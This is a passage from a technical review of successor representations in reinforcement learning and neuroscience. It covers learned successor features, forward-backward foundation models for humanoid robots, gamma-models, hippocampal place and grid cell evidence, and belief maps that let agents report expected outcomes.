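According to Carvalho and colleagues, researchers have designed the features by hand in most work. That is hard to do for raw images. In *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) used a neural network to learn the features. One part of the network turned the image into features, a second predicted their discounted sum, a third predicted the reward as a weighted sum of them, and a fourth was trained to reconstruct the image from them. In a small maze, this agent did about as well as a standard deep Q-learning agent. When the researchers raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 3, the agent only had to relearn the reward weights w to correct its value estimate at the far end of the maze.

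The fourth part was there to keep the features informative. The temporal-difference rule pushes ψ(s) towards φ(n) + γψ(n), where n is the next state. A network that also learns φ can satisfy this rule perfectly by ignoring the image. With γ = 0.9, suppose every feature is 0.1 in every state and every entry of ψ is 1. The target is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, so the error is zero everywhere, but the features carry no information. In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) proved that such constant solutions always exist. They also found that a network trained by this rule alone drifted towards one, and its predictions for different states became almost identical.

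An overseer who watched only the training error would think that all was well. Each of the earlier remedies has a cost:

- Redrawing the image forces the features to keep information about it, but that includes irrelevant detail, and a small object that matters may cover only a few pixels.
- Forcing the features to differ from each other (orthogonality) takes extra computation.
- Training the features in advance means another round of training whenever the environment changes.

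Chua and colleagues' own remedy drops the error on ψ. Their network learns w by predicting rewards while the features are held fixed, and it learns the features and ψ by ordinary Q-learning on ψ·w. Constant features no longer give zero error, because rewards differ between states. In a 3D environment with four rooms, two of them slippery, they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. Once the chance of replacement reached 30%, theirs was the only successor-feature method they tried that still learned the second task well.

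They also trained a separate network to work out the true successor representation of a small maze from the learned ψ. Its error was low both when the agent saw the whole maze and when it saw only what was in front of it. So ψ contained the information about future states, but people couldn't read it directly from the numbers, and extracting it took a second network trained on the right answers.

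### Answering for any reward

A feature-based agent can only re-evaluate rewards that its features can express. To remove that limit, researchers returned to predicting states, using a form that works when states are continuous. The successor representation gives the expected discounted number of visits to each single state, and the successor measure gives it for any region of states, such as all positions within a metre of the cabinet.

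A network can't store a separate visit frequency for every region of the state space, so forward-backward (FB) representations compute it from two shorter lists of numbers. The backward network B maps any future state s′ to a list of d numbers. The forward network F maps the present state s, the action a and a code z to another list of d numbers. The code z specifies a policy and is also a list of d numbers. The networks are trained with a temporal-difference rule, without any rewards, so that F(s, a, z)·B(s′) matches how often policy z will visit s′ after taking action a in s, relative to how common s′ is in the training data.

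After training, the agent can take on a new reward in three steps:

1. Sample states from the training data and work out the reward r(s′) in each.
2. Average B(s′) × r(s′) over the sample. This average is the code z for the new task.
3. In each state, take the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z, which estimates the Q-value.

The delivery robot example shows why this works. Suppose the robot's four states are equally common in the data. The earlier table lists 7.29 visits to the depot from S, so F·B(depot) must be 7.29 ÷ ¼ = 29.16. If the reward is one point in the depot and zero elsewhere, z is ¼ × B(depot), and F·z is 7.29, the same value as before. To reach a particular state, the agent can use B of that state as its code. To imitate a recording, it can average B over the recorded states.

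Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, note that F is a list of successor features whose underlying features come from B. So an FB agent is a successor-feature agent that learns its own features, which nobody has named. It can find the best policy for every reward only if the lists are long enough and the training data cover every state.

### What these agents have achieved

Researchers call an agent of this kind zero-shot, because it takes on new tasks without further learning. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in one environment and can then immediately produce nearly optimal policies for a broad family of rewards. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) built one for a simulated human body. They found that FB training tends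 to settle on a few poor policies when the data cover too little, so they added a penalty that keeps the movements close to those in about 29 hours of recorded human motion.

They compared it with specialist agents, which they trained from scratch for each reward, pose or motion:

| Test | Specialists | Zero-shot model (25 million parameters) | Zero-shot model (288 million parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
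| Average return over 45 rewards | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| Reaching one of 50 poses | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Following a motion not used in training | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The smaller model averaged 73.4% of the specialists' scores across all the tests. It needed about 12 seconds to work out and perform a new task, whereas a planner with access to the true simulator took at least half an hour and earned about 18% more reward. Fifty people compared videos of the reward tasks and judged the zero-shot model's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialist's in 4%. The zero-shot model struggled with movements on the ground and could not handle objects or navigate.

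Li and colleagues put a similar model on a real robot, the Unitree G1. Using a single network, the robot followed dances, held poses and performed tasks specified by simple rewards, such as "walk backwards with raised arms". It stayed on its feet when people pushed or kicked it, and got up after they dragged it to the ground. The researchers judged its performance mostly by eye. To prepare the model for the real world, they varied masses and friction during training and hid some measurements from the policy. In simulation, this made the model 2% worse at following motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse on rewards than an idealized version. With a 4 kg weight on its torso, the robot could not balance on one leg for five seconds, but after a search for a better code z, it balanced for more than fifteen with no change to the network.

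More recent work adds terrain perception and multiple objectives. In *P-BFM* (2026), the code z specifies what the robot should do, and a policy that perceives the terrain determines how to do it. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested FB on tasks where a user sets the balance between objectives such as speed and energy. Plain FB did poorly, probably because exploring without rewards does not favour the states that matter for those objectives. It outperformed the leading specialized methods once the researchers used the objectives to guide exploration and added a second training signal based on the actual rewards.

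People can only partly interpret the code z. Li and colleagues call their codes interpretable because codes for similar styles of movement lie close together. This helps someone recognize a code that resembles a familiar one, but the individual numbers still have no clear meaning. Chen and colleagues' equations partly translate codes by matching each named objective to a direction in the space of codes. A code usually has far more numbers than there are objectives, though, so most codes can't be described in terms of those objectives. The same reward can also produce different codes. When Li and colleagues computed the code for one arm-raising reward from different samples of states, the robot raised its arm in different ways.

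### Drawing samples of the future

Dividing the successor measure by its total gives a probability distribution over future states. A model that draws samples from this distribution is called a gamma-model or geometric horizon model. Each sample is a state the agent might be in if the process stopped with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9 and counting from the next step, a perfect model of the delivery robot starting from S would return the corridor 10% of the time, the depot 81% and the side room 9%.

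Such a model can learn from single moves, again by temporal-difference learning but with samples in place of sums. After a move from s to n, the training target is n with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from the model's current prediction at n.

The first gamma-models used generative adversarial networks and normalizing flows, two older methods for generating realistic samples. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes these as hard to train when γ is close to 1, where the predictions extend far into the future. One likely reason is that at γ = 0.99, 99% of the model's training targets come from its own predictions. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) instead uses flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a sample. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) trains one such model at several discounts at once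 and requires its short-range and long-range predictions to agree, which improves the long-range ones.

For a human reader, samples have a big advantage over codes because each one is a state. If the states are images, the reader can see where the agent may end up. The samples don't show when it will get there or by what route, though, and they may miss rare outcomes. A set of 20 samples from the delivery robot's model has a 15% chance of not including the side room.

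### Two variants from 2026

Yu and Lengyel build their hierarchical successor representation from options, which are stretches of behaviour that each have their own policy and stopping rule. Each row of this representation holds the visits expected during the current option, plus the discounted row of the state where the option ends. It varies less with the policy than the ordinary successor representation does. For transfer to new tasks, they recommend averaging these representations over the best policies for a range of practice tasks.

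They then break the averaged table down into a small number of parts with no negative entries. In mazes with several rooms, these parts line up with rooms and with the bottlenecks between them, so a person with a map could label one of the learned features "the north-east room". The same procedure on the ordinary table gives overlapping parts that are hard to tell apart. Because the table is averaged over practice tasks, it stays the same when the agent takes up a new goal. This stability helps with transfer, but it makes the table less useful for watching a particular agent, since it cannot show which goal the agent has taken up.

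*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) describes a table that predicts only where a run ends. It has a row for each state in which the run can continue and a column for each final state. With 10,000 states, five of them final, the table has about 50,000 entries, compared with 100 million for the successor representation. Each entry sums the weights of all paths from the row's state to the column's final state under a default policy, and costs along a path reduce its weight.

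Suppose that D and X are endings for the delivery robot, and that the penalty for each step multiplies a path's weight by 0.9. With the usual chances of 90% for D and 10% for X, the row for C is 0.81 and 0.09, and the row for S is 0.729 and 0.081. Now suppose the robot can choose its door but, as the theory requires, receives a penalty for departing from these default chances. The best policy multiplies each default chance by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward at that ending, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If X has nine times the weight of D, the two products are equal and the robot goes through each door half the time.

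The table does not depend on the rewards at the endings, which makes it very good for transfer. The agent can work out the best values for any new final rewards with one multiplication. A person could read from the table how easily the robot would reach each ending by default, but she would also need the final rewards to know which ending the robot will favour.

### What nobody thought to count

The courier robot's long way round passes through a fire door. One version of the cautious policy closes the door behind it, and another leaves it wedged open, but both use the same energy and time. Both versions have the row 5.70, 0 and 0.48 at A. No choice of weights can give them different values, since the weights only multiply these three numbers. The engineer sees a careful robot in both cases, and because the features are easy to read, she may be more confident than she should be.

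Adding a fourth feature for open fire doors would solve the problem, but only if the designer had thought of fire doors. Learned features might represent the door without anyone specifying it, depending on how they are trained. Chua and colleagues' method relies on rewards to keep the features informative, so its training doesn't encourage the network to represent a door that never affects the reward. Training a network to reconstruct the image gives more encouragement, although the door would be mixed in with everything else in the picture.

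Unlike the other forms, FB representations let an engineer ask about a specific event after training without retraining anything, even though the learned features have no names. Suppose she hears about the fire door only after training. She can sample states, mark each one 1 if the door is open and 0 if it isn't, and average B(s′) × mark to get a second code, z′. Then F(s, a, z)·z′ estimates how much discounted time the robot will spend with the door open while it follows policy z.

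The accuracy of the answer depends on both networks. If B gives nearly the same list to pictures with the door open and pictures with it closed, the estimate will be nearly useless, and the number alone won't reveal the problem. The humanoid results above are weak evidence here, because they measure how well the agents moved, not how accurate F·z′ is for such questions. Some questions can't be answered from the model at all. The state of Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid consists of 358 numbers about its own body, so it could knock over a cabinet without any of its predictions including the cabinet.

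Of these forms, only samples might let a person notice an open door that she was not looking for. The model would have to generate whole scenes, the door would have to be in view, and the person would need the patience to look through the images.

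## Evidence from human choices and brain recordings

An agent that stores a successor representation (SR) adapts immediately when a reward changes but not when a route changes. In *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested whether people show the same asymmetry.

### Changing the reward or changing the route

Participants first learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. The sequence A, C, E was worth 10 points, and the sequence B, D, F was worth 1 point. In the next phase, the sequences started from the middle pictures, C and D. In one condition, the rewards had swapped, so E was now worth 1 point and F was worth 10. In the other, the transitions had swapped, so C led to F and D led to E, while E and F kept their original rewards. At the end, participants said whether they would rather start from A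 or B.

Both changes make B the better start. But nobody had seen A or B since the change, so participants had to combine the new information with what they remembered from the first phase. With γ = 0.9, different kinds of learner would value the two starting pictures as follows:

| Learner | A and B after the rewards swap | A and B after the transitions swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
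| Successor representation, one-step rule | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Model-based | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |

The model-free learner has no chance to correct its stored values for A and B. In the SR learner's row for A, the entry for E stays at 0.81 in both conditions, so the learner computes the right value for A after the rewards swap but the wrong one after the transitions swap.

People changed their preferences more after the rewards swapped than after the transitions swapped. Pure model-free learning predicts no change in either condition, and pure model-based learning predicts an equal change in both. People still adjusted somewhat to the swapped transitions, which a learner relying only on a stored SR would not do, so Momennejad and colleagues favoured a mixture of an SR and model-based planning. They found a similar difference between the conditions in a second study, where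 participants chose their own way through the steps.

This is good evidence against the two pure accounts but weaker evidence for the SR, because a model-based learner who found new transitions harder to remember than new rewards would also show a gap. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) applies a model based on episodic memory, the recall of particular past events, to the same task. It also notes that researchers traditionally took success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning.

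The SR itself can also be fixed. Russek and colleagues tried recomputing the table before every choice. They also tried replay, in which the agent uses the time between moves to go back over stored transitions and update its table as if it were making those moves again. In the picture task, someone who has learned that C leads to F could replay the move from A to C, which would add F to the row for A without A appearing on the screen again.

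| Version | New reward in an explored maze | Blocked route | New reward that requires different choices on the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step rule | Solves it | Fails | Fails |
| Recomputed at choice | Solves it | Solves it | Fails |
| Updated by replay | Solves it | Solves it with enough replay | Solves it with enough replay |

The last column follows from the fact that the successor table depends on the policy. If an agent has always turned left at a fork, even a freshly recomputed table contains no visits to anything on the right, so a large reward there adds nothing to the value of heading for the fork. The replay version learns about each action separately, so it can discover that turning right is now better.

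So a person who partly adjusts to swapped transitions might be doing some model-based planning, or might be using an SR updated by a little replay. It is hard to distinguish the two from choices alone. Researchers could instead look at what the person or animal did before the reward appeared. A stored SR reflects the learner's own movements, so how much an animal benefits from exploring a maze should depend on how it explored. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) builds a model of Tolman's latent learning on this idea.

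If people use successor features across several tasks, they should approach a new task by reusing whichever old policy does best under the new rewards, even if an untried policy would do better. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task Reinforcement Learning in Humans*, gave people a two-step task with several features whose worth kept changing. In three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, participants who learned the task tended to carry old policies over to new rewards, as generalized policy improvement predicts. The model predicts little about the other participants, because they had no learned policies to reuse.

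### A place cell as one column of the table

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that animals need for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that fire mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In the traditional view, these cells together represent the animal's current location.

A recording might show three things about prediction that are easy to confuse. Activity can *resemble* an SR, meaning that it has the shape the equations give. Future states can be *decodable* from the activity, meaning that a researcher can use it to work out what is coming better than by guessing. And the animal can *use* the prediction, meaning that changing the prediction would change what the animal does. Decodability is easy to achieve. On a one-way track, activity that represents only the rat's current location is enough for a researcher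 to predict where it will be next.

In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed that each place cell stands for one place and fires in proportion to the expected discounted number of visits to that place from the animal's current location. The firing of all the cells at one moment then corresponds to a row of the table M, and the firing of one cell across the whole room corresponds to a column.

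Suppose a rat always runs along a track from place 1 to place 5. With γ = 0.8, the cell for place 4 has a firing rate of 0.51 at place 1, 0.64 at place 2, 0.8 at place 3 and 1 at place 4. It is silent at place 5 because the rat won't return to place 4. Since the cell fires in anticipation of place 4, its field stretches backwards from there, against the direction of travel.

In an open room where the rat wanders at random, the same calculation gives a roughly round field that fades with distance, as does a purely spatial account. Stachenfeld and colleagues compared the SR with two spatial accounts, one based on straight-line distance and the other on the length of the path around obstacles. Fields that stay mostly on one side of a wall rule out the straight-line account, because only the SR and path-length accounts predict them. Telling those two apart requires a habit in the rat's movement,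 such as always running one way.

Several recordings fit the proposal. Place fields skew backwards in rats that run repeatedly in one direction along a track. When experimenters put a barrier in a maze, forcing rats to detour, fields near the barrier changed more than fields further away. In another experiment, rats swam one way round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The segment with the platform had the most place fields, and the segment just before it had the second most, as backward skew would suggest.

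In the pool experiment, place fields near the platform were about the same size as fields elsewhere, although the SR predicts they should be larger. Stachenfeld and colleagues note this mismatch and call the SR an incomplete account of how reward affects place cells.

The idea also applies beyond physical space, because a state can be anything. People's hippocampal activity was more alike for pictures that tended to appear close together in a random sequence. In a virtual city with teleports, hippocampal activity for different objects became more similar if the objects were close in space or in travel time, and each kind of closeness had its own effect.

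The effects of walls on place cells are weaker evidence of prediction than they seem, because theorists had already explained them with boundary vector cells, which fire when there is a wall at a certain distance and direction. De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, combined this explanation with the successor representation by using boundary vector cells as the features and treating place cells as their successor features. Their model accounts well for what happens when experimenters stretch a room or insert a barrier. But if the inputs already respond to walls, a response to walls in the output is only weak evidence that the output predicts anything.

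### Grid cells

Grid cells are found in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places that together form a triangular lattice. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that these cells hold a compressed version of M, made from its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M assigns a number to each place, and multiplying it by M scales all the numbers by the same factor. The eigenvectors that grow the most vary slowly across the room, and a few of them are enough to rebuild a smoothed M with less noise. This smoothing doesn't blur together places on opposite sides of a wall.

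Walls limit where an animal can go, so they also shape these patterns. Recorded grids and the eigenvectors both line up with the walls of a square room but point in more varied directions in a circular one. In both, the two halves of a grid differ more in a trapezoid than in a square. The match is worse in rectangular rooms, where the eigenvectors can have a different spacing along each wall while real grids keep nearly the same spacing in every direction. Related work found that forbidding negative values makes the patterns more regular, which suggests that the compression idea could still hold with extra constraints.

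Researchers can also interpret the same recording differently. In *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015) recorded from rats in two connected compartments. At first the grid pattern repeated in each compartment, but over several days it became a single pattern across both. The team interpreted this change as a global measure of space forming. Stachenfeld and colleagues interpret it as the rats learning how the compartments connect, and point out that the grids became less regular as they merged. An SR theorist would expect this irregularity because a wall with a doorway makes the space more complicated to move through than an open floor.

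### Locking a door without moving a wall

Adding a barrier changes the routes, but it also changes the shape of the room and how the animal behaves. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, changed only the routes. Five rats moved between four identical boxes by pushing through swing doors. The experimenters could lock a door in one or both directions, using small locks at the top that a rat couldn't see unless it reared up. A locked door wouldn't open but otherwise looked and felt the same as before.

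Within the first quarter of a session, the rats learned to push less on locked doors. They still pushed less on those doors in the final session, after the experimenters had unlocked them, so they still expected the doors to be locked.

Their place cells did not track the changes in connections. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells in the hippocampal region CA1 on days when they locked one door both ways. Only 13 changed in the way expected of cells that signal connections, no more than changed between two sessions with every door open. Of the 56 cells with a field near a locked door, three changed this way. The results were similar for another 161 cells on days when all four doors opened only one way.

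The comparison between two open sessions controls for the ordinary drift of place cells over time, which might otherwise have been mistaken for learning about the door. The researchers also left out the runs between boxes and analysed only the periods when rats were searching for food, because a locked door alters the speed and direction of a rat's runs, and both can affect firing.

This is a serious problem for the claim that CA1 place cells encode an SR. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the predicted effects may appear only when behaviour is more repetitive. Alternatively, CA1 may predict only about a second ahead. A rat exploring a 60-centimetre box will rarely pass through any given door within a second, so locking the door should hardly change the firing. But predictions that short would also be very hard to distinguish from a plain record of position.

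Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, found about that figure for CA1 and a much longer one for the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. They used simulated place cells as features and learned successor features from the recorded paths of rodents, with samples roughly a tenth of a second apart. CA1 cells fitted best with γ = 0.9, which reaches about ten samples, or one second, ahead. The best fit for subiculum cells was γ = 0.995, or about 20 seconds.

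Rats and mice run along walls and linger in corners, so at the longer horizon the model's cells develop fields that stretch along walls or cover several corners. These cells resemble ones that other researchers had found in the subiculum and described as separate types. Under the same classification rule, 35.6% of the model's cells and 41.1% of the 1,285 recorded cells were boundary cells. In a square arena, 5% of the model's cells and 7% of the recorded cells were corner cells.

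To compare whole populations, Bennett and colleagues divided each cell's firing map into nine squares, measured how similar the squares were to one another, and correlated the result between model and brain:

| Model | Fit to subiculum | Fit to CA1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successor features from real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Successor features from random walks | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Simulated place cells alone | 0.79 | 0.81 |

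In the subiculum, successor features computed from the animals' real paths fitted the recordings better than those from a random walk or simple place cells, while the differences in CA1 could easily be chance. The random-walk version accounted for most of the gain over simple place cells, and including the animals' own habits added 0.04. Subiculum fields also shifted against the animals' main direction of travel, though the correlation was weak (−0.22). The evidence for a predictive map is therefore stronger in the subiculum than in the place cells the theory first described, but it shows only that the recorded activity resembles successor features.

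### Dots that never appear

Anticipation in the brain is easier to show when the expected thing fails to arrive. Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, used this approach with white dots on a black screen. Each of 35 participants saw one sequence of four dots, A, B, C and D. A dot lasted a tenth of a second, and the whole sequence took less than half a second. Participants saw the sequence 512 times before the main task, which mixed 384 full sequences with 192 trials that showed only one dot.

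If only B appears, an SR has positive entries for C and D but not for A. If the brain instead merely links things that occur together, B should reactivate A as well as C. The experiment therefore depended on comparing later dots with earlier ones.

The researchers measured activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Each small patch of V1 responds to one part of the visual field. In a separate scan, the researchers flashed single dots at each of eight locations to find the corresponding patches. This let them measure activity in the patch for C while the screen at C was empty.

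When a single dot appeared, the patches for later dots were more active than the patches for earlier dots, a difference far too large to be chance. The design and analysis dealt with several simpler explanations:

- Activity could have spilled over from a neighbouring patch. No two dots in a sequence were neighbours, and B was always directly opposite A, so closeness in time did not mean closeness on the screen.
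- The whole visual cortex could have become more active, for example because participants were paying attention. The researchers subtracted the activity at the four locations that were not in the sequence.
- Some locations could simply respond more than others. The patch for B was more active when A had appeared, which made B a later dot, than when C or D had appeared, which made it an earlier one. The same was true of the patch for C.

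The hippocampus has no such layout, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the eight locations from its activity patterns. The classifier was right only 15% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, but this was reliably above chance across participants. On the single-dot trials, its output favoured later dots in the sequence over earlier ones. The difference peaked about 4.7 seconds after the dot appeared, which fits a brief response to the dot better than a constant bias. A nearby visual area, V2, showed no such effect.

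The evidence for an SR in particular is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry. In V1, the SR model fit modestly better than the co-occurrence model (p = 0.028, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The best-fitting γ averaged 0.14, which gives the next dot a weight of 0.14 and the one after it 0.02. This is almost the same as predicting one step ahead, but the comparison did not include a model that predicted only the next dot. The value of γ also doesn't cleanly measure how far ahead V1 predicts, because in this model it also sets how strongly an expected dot is represented relative to one that appears. A low γ could therefore reflect weak anticipation, a short prediction horizon, or both.

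Two findings do not fit the SR. V1 activity at the locations of earlier dots fell below baseline, whereas an SR predicts no activity there. The hippocampus still showed traces of the sequence in the scan with single flashing dots after the main task, but these traces spread to earlier and later dots alike. A model with a symmetric fall-off in time fitted them better than the SR did. Symmetric links could not have caused the preference for later dots in the main task, so the hippocampus may hold both symmetric links and information that favors later dots.

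Ekman and colleagues also acknowledge that a model-based planner would produce the same discounted pattern by computing future states on the spot. They think a stored prediction is more likely, because participants had no decision to make on the single-dot trials and an earlier study found similar activity when people were attending to something else. They propose changing the sequence and measuring how quickly the predictions adapt, which would be a revaluation experiment using brain activity.

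### How neurons could learn the table

A simulated agent learns M from the difference between what it predicted and what it observed. Researchers know of no mechanism in the hippocampus that computes this difference. The hippocampus does have spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the sending neuron fires just after. The connections therefore come to reflect the order in which the neurons fire, but STDP works only over tens of milliseconds, and a rat takes seconds to get from one place field to another.

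George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, use theta, a hippocampal rhythm of eight to ten cycles per second, to bridge the gap. As a rat crosses a place cell's field, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle. Within each cycle, cells for places just behind the rat therefore fire early and cells for places just ahead fire late. The cycle runs through a stretch of the route in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for the plasticity rule to work.

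In their simulation, an animal ran one way round a five-metre loop for half an hour. The resulting connections accounted for 87% of the variation in a table learned by the usual TD rule. Without the shift in timing, this fell to 63%, the backward skew disappeared, and learning took more than four times as long to reach the halfway mark. Timing mattered less when the animal ran in both directions, as expected, since there is then no overall order to learn. In a more realistic environment, two rooms joined by a doorway, the match was 74%. Some connections switched between exciting and inhibiting the receiving cell, which real neurons do not do, and the model would need additional neurons to avoid this.

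In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) proved that their network of spiking neurons implements TD(λ), a known algorithm that uses eligibility traces. At λ = 0 there is no trace and the algorithm is the one-step rule, while at λ = 1 it learns from whole runs.

In the network, λ depends on how long the animal spends in each state. It is close to 0 at ordinary walking pace and close to 1 during replay, when the hippocampus runs through a route in a fraction of a second. The network can therefore use the same synapses to learn a rough version of the table quickly from replay and then refine it during behaviour. Kahn and colleagues use people's reaction times during learning to look for the corresponding difference.

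More recent models vary the learning rule or the inputs. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* (2025) considers rules that do not depend on which neuron fired first. On a one-way track, such a rule would produce the same table as for an animal that runs both ways, which resembles the symmetric traces in Ekman and colleagues' hippocampal data. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) models a hippocampus that receives information about objects and rewards as well as position, to explain why place cells change where they fire when the context changes.

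These models remove one objection to the theory, that neurons have no way to learn an SR. However, George and colleagues compared one simulation with another, and a proof that a network would learn M under certain conditions is not evidence that the hippocampus meets those conditions.

### Does the brain use the prediction?

No recording so far shows that an animal or person used an SR to make a choice. In Ekman and colleagues' experiment, participants with a stronger V1 preference for later dots were no better at the task (correlation 0.05). But the task was to notice when the last dot came late, and the single-dot trials required no response, so predictions had little chance to help. In Duvelle and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the rats clearly acted on what they knew about the doors, but the firing of their CA1 cells did not reflect that knowledge. It must have been represented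 elsewhere in the brain, or in some feature of the activity that the analysis did not measure, such as which cells fire together or what the rats replay.

Replay is also the main rival explanation for how the hippocampus contributes to choice. At decision points, place cells sometimes fire in sequence along a possible route ahead. A planner could add up the rewards along each sequence and pick the best one without using an SR. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that an SR could not do everything these sequences do, because it averages over all routes. They suggest that the brain might combine the two by running a short sequence forward, then using the stored SR row for the place where it ends to predict what comes after.

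In *Offline Replay Supports Planning in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Momennejad, Otto, Daw and Norman (2018) scanned people who had to revise a plan after rewards changed. People who showed more signs of replay while off the task revised their plans more successfully afterwards. This connects brain activity to choice and supports replay, but it gives little evidence about what replay updates. Replay could update an SR, as in Russek and colleagues' third version, or just the stored values.

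The closest thing to evidence that people use such representations comes from research on successor features. In *Neural Evidence That Humans Reuse Strategies to Solve New Tasks* (2025), Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues trained 38 people on several tasks and then gave them new ones. The participants' choices matched generalized policy improvement better than habit or full model-based planning. During the new tasks, the researchers could use activity in visual and prefrontal cortex to decode the old solutions that this algorithm would reuse. People with stronger traces of these solutions in visual areas also reused them more. This is a correlation, though, and deciding to reuse a solution might well cause someone to picture it.

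Animals with damage to the entorhinal cortex navigate poorly although they can still recognize locations, and their hippocampal cells no longer fire in the right order. This causal evidence fits the idea that grid cells help with planning. But the damage removes everything the region does, so it can't show that losing predictions of future states caused these problems.

A sharper test would change only the prediction. Suppose an experimenter could create a false signal in a rat's brain that the left arm of a maze leads to a particular room. If the rat uses an SR, it should turn left more often when there is food in that room, less often when the room has given it shocks, and about as often as before when the room is empty.

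## Agents trained to report the outcomes they expect

Engineers can train an agent to output its predictions as it learns, whereas neuroscientists have to infer an animal's predictions from its brain activity. Among works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, Saulières counts 17 that use expected states or features of states, more than use any other kind of outcome. Belief maps record expected states alongside the agent's values, and embedded self-prediction makes the agent compute its values from readable predictions. Reward decomposition splits each value by the source or timing of the expected rewards, and temporal policy decomposition estimates the chance of chosen events at each future step.

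### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues begin with an example of what values leave out. An agent stands at a fork where each path leads to a room with two doors, one worth two points and the other worth one. Nothing is random and there is no discounting. An agent that has learned the best policy takes the two-point door in either room, so both paths have a Q-value of 2. The fork's value is therefore 2 whichever path the agent is about to take, and that number doesn't show which room it expects to enter.

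Their solution is to collect the missing information while the agent learns. For every state and action, the belief map H holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every state-action pair. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the matching row of H:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(n, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(n, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here n is the next state, a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in n, and 1(s, a) is 1 for the current state and action and 0 for all others. The second line is the TD rule for the successor representation, extended to actions. It is a belief map because it uses the same moves, learning rate and a\* as the first line.

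If both tables start at zero, the map and the Q-values always agree. Multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by the reward for its state and action, then adding up the results, gives exactly Q(s, a) at every point in training. The proof is by induction:

1. At the start, both sides are zero.
2. Suppose they are equal before an update. The new row of H is (1 − α) times the old row plus α times [1(s, a) + γH(n, a\*)].
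3. Multiply this by the rewards. The old row gives the old Q(s, a), the term 1(s, a) gives r, and H(n, a\*) gives Q(n, a\*). The total is (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(n, a\*)], which is the new Q-value.

The proof requires each state-action pair to have a fixed reward. In blackjack, the same hand can win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added four end states to the game: bust, won, drew and lost. They also proved the result for Monte Carlo learning, which updates from whole episodes, and for double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables and so needs two maps.

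The successor table and the Q-table agree even when both are wrong. On the delivery robot's third morning of learning, the successor table's entry for the depot in row S was 0.101, but the true value was 7.29. If each step in the depot earns one point, the Q-value learned from the same moves is also 0.101. The successor table therefore still explains the agent's Q-value.

An agent's reported expectations can help explain why it behaves badly. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent for 500,000 games and another on a small, fixed set of recorded moves. They compared what the two expected after drawing a card with a hand of 7 against the dealer's 5. The second agent gave more weight to going bust, which explained why it tended to stop drawing early. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the busts it expected would take at least two cards. Simulating this agent with a fair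 deck would show it stopping early, but not that it overestimated the danger, because the simulated hands would go bust at the true rate.

In cartpole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions, speeds and angles into 162 boxes, and the agent's map predicted a wider spread of future states than the cart passed through. This happened because each box covers many exact situations with different futures, and the agent had averaged over them. Someone reading the map could easily mistake the spread for randomness in the pole's motion, but the physics is not random.

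In the taxi task, the agent drives across a grid to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. At first, its map showed several overlapping routes, which narrowed to one as the trip went on. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed different but equally good routes, like the two paths at the fork. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

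These examples are encouraging, but the researchers interpreted the maps themselves and did not measure how often a map leads an engineer to the right diagnosis.

### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

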